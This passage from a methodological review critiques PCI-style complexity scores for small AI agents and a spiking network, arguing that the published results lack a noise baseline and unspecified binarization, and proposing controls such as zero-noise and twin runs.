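Plotting the score against the number of 1s removes this effect, and the two curves then coincide. The same plot also ranks the original chain above the slow one. Of the 16 numbers of 1s that both chains can reach, the slow chain scores lower at eight and the two tie at the other eight. When half the entries are 1, for example, the slow chain scores 0.94 and the original scores 1.09. This comparison ignores the size of the responses, as does any comparison at a fixed active fraction, so it suits an experimenter who wants to compare only response patterns.

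Averaging a curve into a single number would bring back the arbitrary choice, because the average depends on the range of cut-offs. For cut-offs from 0 to 1, the original chain's average is 1.78. About two thirds of that comes from cut-offs of 0.5 and above, where the matrix contains only the pulse.

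## Artificial agents scored without a noise baseline

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (December 2025), Phua disturbed small trained agents with noise and gave each a score modelled on PCI. The agent built to share information most widely scored lowest, the opposite of what would be expected if more integration simply meant more complexity. But Phua does not describe any step that separates the effects of the disturbance from what the agents would have done anyway, so the scores may reflect their ordinary activity.

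### The agents and their scores

The agents move around a small grid world and see a 7 × 7 patch of it. Two cues appear briefly, and the agent has to report each of them later, in an episode of at most 32 steps. Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that always knew the right action, and compared three designs:

- The feedforward agent chooses each action from its current view and carries nothing over to the next step.
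- The recurrent agent also keeps a hidden state, which it updates at every step.
- The workspace agent has four memory slots of 16 numbers each, which the rest of the network reads. It follows global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes at once.

To score an agent, Phua injects a pulse of noise into the workspace and records the workspace states that follow. He then converts the states to 0s and 1s and compresses them with a Lempel-Ziv method like the one in gzip. For each design, the table gives the results of 20 training runs that differ only in their random seed.

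| Agent | Mean score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedforward | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Recurrent | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Workspace | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Random variation between training runs does not explain the workspace agent's low score, because the gap between its score and the recurrent agent's is more than 20 times the spread between seeds. The order of the other two agents is uncertain, because their average scores are about 1.5 standard errors apart.

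Integrated information theory, the theory behind PCI, leads to the opposite expectation because it ties consciousness to integration. The low PCI of people in deep sleep and anaesthesia agrees with the theory, according to the review *Integrated information theory* (2026). Someone who applied this to artificial agents would expect the design with the most sharing to score highest. They would not expect the feedforward agent to do so, since the theory assigns no integrated information to a purely feedforward network.

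### What the method leaves open

Phua describes the score without giving the cut-off for turning the recorded states into 0s and 1s. Phua may have split each signal at its mean, the example *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) gives when introducing Lempel-Ziv complexity, or used another method.

The feedforward and recurrent agents have no workspace, so it is also unclear what the pulse disturbed in them and which of their units were recorded. In a separate test of noise tolerance, Phua added noise to the hidden state of a recurrent agent without a workspace, but the feedforward agent has no hidden state to disturb.

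Phua also doesn't specify the normalization. Phua describes the score as the size of a compressed file, but a value such as 0.84 can't be a file size, so the program must divide by something. If it divides by the uncompressed size, the score depends on the storage format. Gzip slightly enlarges a file of 2,048 random binary digits stored eight to a byte, but shrinks the same sequence to about a fifth of its size or less when each digit is stored as a text character.

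The description also doesn't mention a correction for source entropy. Without one, the number of 1s alone could explain the ranking. On the usual Lempel-Ziv scale, long random matrices with active fractions of 27%, 23% and 6% would score about 0.84, 0.78 and 0.33. Publishing the three active fractions would show whether they could account for the ranking here.

### Why a workspace might lower the score

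Phua offers three explanations, which could all be true. The first is that many units depend on the same shared state and so change together, and this redundancy makes their activity easy to compress. The second is that the bottleneck and normalization pull the workspace towards a few stable patterns, so the effects of a pulse die away instead of branching out. The third is that the other agents' high scores may come from disorganized behaviour, especially after the pulse has pushed those agents into situations they never met in training.

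The agents' performance gives some support to the third explanation. In the main version of the task, information about the cues could reach an agent only through a workspace. The feedforward and recurrent agents therefore had to guess, and their accuracy was 16% and 15%, close to the chance level of 14%, while the workspace agent reached 91%. The complexity scores come from a later experiment based on the same task. If that experiment also used the same wiring, Phua compared an agent that could do the task with two that could not.

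The second explanation fits less easily with the noise test, in which noise of only 4% of the normal variation in the workspace cut the agent's accuracy from 100% to 75%. A fading response is still possible, because the noise entered just before the network read the workspace and had no time to fade. Another agent in the study could help settle this. It has the same kind of workspace plus a compressed summary of its own internal state, and it kept more than 80% accuracy with noise of 50%. If stability lowers the complexity score, this agent should score below the ordinary workspace agent, but Phua's table of scores doesn't include it.

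A simpler possibility, I think, is that the workspace is a memory. Cues arrive rarely, the four slots seldom all fill up, and a slot keeps its contents until a later write replaces them. Much of the recording may therefore repeat from step to step, with or without a pulse. In the extreme case, where 64 random binary digits stay unchanged for 32 steps, the Lempel-Ziv count is about 15 words, nearly all from the first step, and the PCI score is about 0.08.

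Phua treats the result as specific to these agents and this way of measuring them, not as a refutation of PCI or integrated information theory. PCI is computed from many channels recorded in a brain with rich spontaneous activity, while the agents' score is computed by compressing one internal trajectory in an engineered system. Phua recommends finding out which perturbations and recordings make the score rise with integration before anyone uses it across architectures. This caution is reasonable, and the missing comparison with undisturbed activity strengthens it, since it is not yet clear that the scores measure a response at all.

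### Separating the pulse from ordinary activity

The best reason for doubt is that the feedforward agent has the highest score. Its network carries nothing from one step to the next, so a one-step pulse is gone by the following step. The pulse can affect later behavior only if it changes an action, because the agent then moves somewhere else and sees something different.

An invented example shows how raw activity can hide a response. A unit's activity varies over eight steps, and a pulse adds 1 at the first step, then half as much at each later step. The first two rows use the unit's own mean as the cut-off, and the last row uses 0.2.

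| Recording | Values | Binary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undisturbed | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 | 00101101 |
| Perturbed | 4, 1.5, 4.25, 1.13, 5.06, 9.03, 2.02, 6.01 | 00101101 |
| Difference | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 11100000 |

The perturbed and undisturbed runs produce the same binary row, so they get the same score. That score comes entirely from the unit's ordinary activity, even though the pulse had an effect.

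The easiest control is to rerun the procedure with the noise strength set to 0 and everything else unchanged. If the three agents still score about 0.84, 0.78 and 0.33, the pulse contributed little to the ranking. The scores would no longer be perturbational, but they would still have some meaning, since *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* and others have found that the complexity of unstimulated brain activity also varies with consciousness.

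As with the simulated brain's sPCI, equal scores would not prove that the agents failed to respond, but a twin run would show any response directly. The experimenter should give the perturbed agent the same sequence of views as the undisturbed one, just as two runs of a language model should receive the same text. Otherwise, one different action would leave the agents viewing different parts of the grid.

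*A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) is a precedent for scoring the difference. It perturbs nodes in networks of three to five nodes. For each perturbed node, it sums the differential complexity of all the other nodes' responses, then takes the highest of these totals.

If an experimenter records 64 units of Phua's feedforward agent for 32 steps, pulses all of them at the first step and sets the cut-off at zero, the matrix has 64 ones followed by 1,984 zeros. That makes three words and a PCI of 0.08. If the recording starts one step later, the matrix contains only zeros and has no score. The agent with the highest published score would therefore have almost no response to measure. The workspace agent might also do badly, because noise that stays in the slots would fill the matrix with ones.

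Testing a range of cut-offs would then show whether the order of the agents depends on the unspecified binarization rule. This needs no new runs if Phua kept the original recordings. An experimenter could also combine the controls by running the twin procedure with a zero-size pulse. Every difference should be exactly zero, and a nonzero difference would mean that the runs were mismatched, for example because they used different random seeds.

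### Subtracting the incorrect trials

Phua's own remedy is to subtract each agent's average score on incorrect trials from its average on correct ones. If failure makes activity disorganized and hard to compress, an agent could get a high raw score by failing often. The difference shows whether complexity is higher when the agent succeeds. Subtracting also removes anything that adds the same amount to every trial's score, such as the file format's fixed overhead.

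The contrast doesn't remove ordinary activity that differs between success and failure. Even when no pulse is given, an agent that has lost its way sees different things from one that is about to answer correctly. The response to a pulse may also depend on the input. *Models, networks and algorithmic complexity* (2016) argues mathematically that a network trained to recognize a rare class, such as images of hands, will probably propagate a perturbation readily while it processes an image of a hand, but not while it processes something else.

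Accurate agents are also difficult to test because they make few mistakes. In the two-cue experiment, the workspace agent reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes, which is about three failures across 20 seeds with 32 test episodes each. If the pulse itself causes most of the failures, comparing successes with failures amounts to comparing trials in which the pulse had little effect with trials in which it had a large one.

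Phua tested whether the contrast helps to predict how much accuracy an agent loses in unfamiliar conditions. A measure of how widely information spreads between workspace slots explained about 15% of the variation in this loss between agents. Adding the contrast raised this to about 17%, which Phua calls modest. Higher values on these measures went with larger losses.

Even a column of random numbers would improve such a fit slightly. If the fit starts at 15%, the column would add 0.85/(n − 2) on average, where n is the number of agents, or about 1.1 percentage points for 80 agents and 2.2 for 40. The extra 2 points are therefore weak evidence that the contrast measures anything useful.

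### A spiking network with a falling score

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Phua's result or repeated the study with these controls. Swaminathan (2026), in *From Representation to Experience*, computed another PCI-like score for a spiking network called Maya and interpreted a low value in the opposite way to Phua. Maya's units either fire or stay silent at each step, so its activity is already a string of 0s and 1s and needs no cut-off. The score still needs a baseline, because the string doesn't show which spikes the perturbation caused.

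Swaminathan adds random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the weights of one layer, shows the network a batch of images, and counts Lempel-Ziv words in the 8,192 resulting digits. The score is the average over ten trials. It fell from 0.310 in a basic version of the network to 0.261 in a version trained further and given nine extra mechanisms with names such as fear and wisdom. The drop was about twice the limit set before the experiment. Swaminathan presents it as a signal of a genuine internal state, arguing that a calm and organized system responds more coherently.

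In people, PCI drops during sleep and anaesthesia. Phua reported a low score as a failed prediction, while Swaminathan reported one as a success. Unless researchers agree beforehand whether a rise or a fall in the score is evidence for an internal state, they can interpret almost any change as support.

Swaminathan also ran three controls and published the results, although they weaken the claim:

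- **Training.** Training the basic version for longer, without the added mechanisms, lowered its score to 0.277. That is about two thirds of the original drop.
- **Shuffling.** Randomly reordering the digits destroys any pattern but keeps the number of spikes. The difference between the two versions grew in all three seeds, for example from 0.070 to 0.113.
- **Perturbation size.** The difference was 0.219 with a perturbation of 0.02, 0.049 with 0.05 and 0.006 with 0.10.

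The shuffling result suggests that the number of spikes is a cause. The formula leaves out source entropy, so a network that fires less tends to score lower. For long random strings, a fall in the active fraction from 5.6% to 4.4% alone would lower the score from 0.31 to 0.26.

The two versions differ most when the perturbation is smallest. If this trend continues down to zero, the difference lies in their ordinary activity. A run with unchanged weights would test this, but the smallest perturbation in the published sweep is 0.02.

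### Testing a mechanism directly

Other recent work on small agents measures what a particular component does instead of using complexity scores. In *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, Sanyal (2026) built grid-world agents with a feedback loop that sustains a sensation after its cause has gone. Sanyal set the loop's internal noise to zero in the main runs, disabled the loop at step 3 of an episode, and compared the agent with a sham run in which the loop stayed intact. Over the next 150 steps, the total sensory signal fell by 20% in one agent and 28% in another, and did not change in an agent built without the loop.

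This comparison measures the size of the difference, so it needs neither a noise baseline nor a binary cut-off. Sanyal concedes that the result is partly circular, since the loop was designed to make the signal last, and does not claim that the agents are conscious. But the sham run establishes that the loop caused the lasting signal. Phua's scores don't establish a similar causal link from the pulse to the complexity.

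*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes testing whether a workspace agent's network uses the contents of its workspace, not just whether it has one or performs better with one. The causal test is exact because it uses a model built so that a researcher can list every pathway. The result applies to that mechanism and does not provide a general score for comparing networks.
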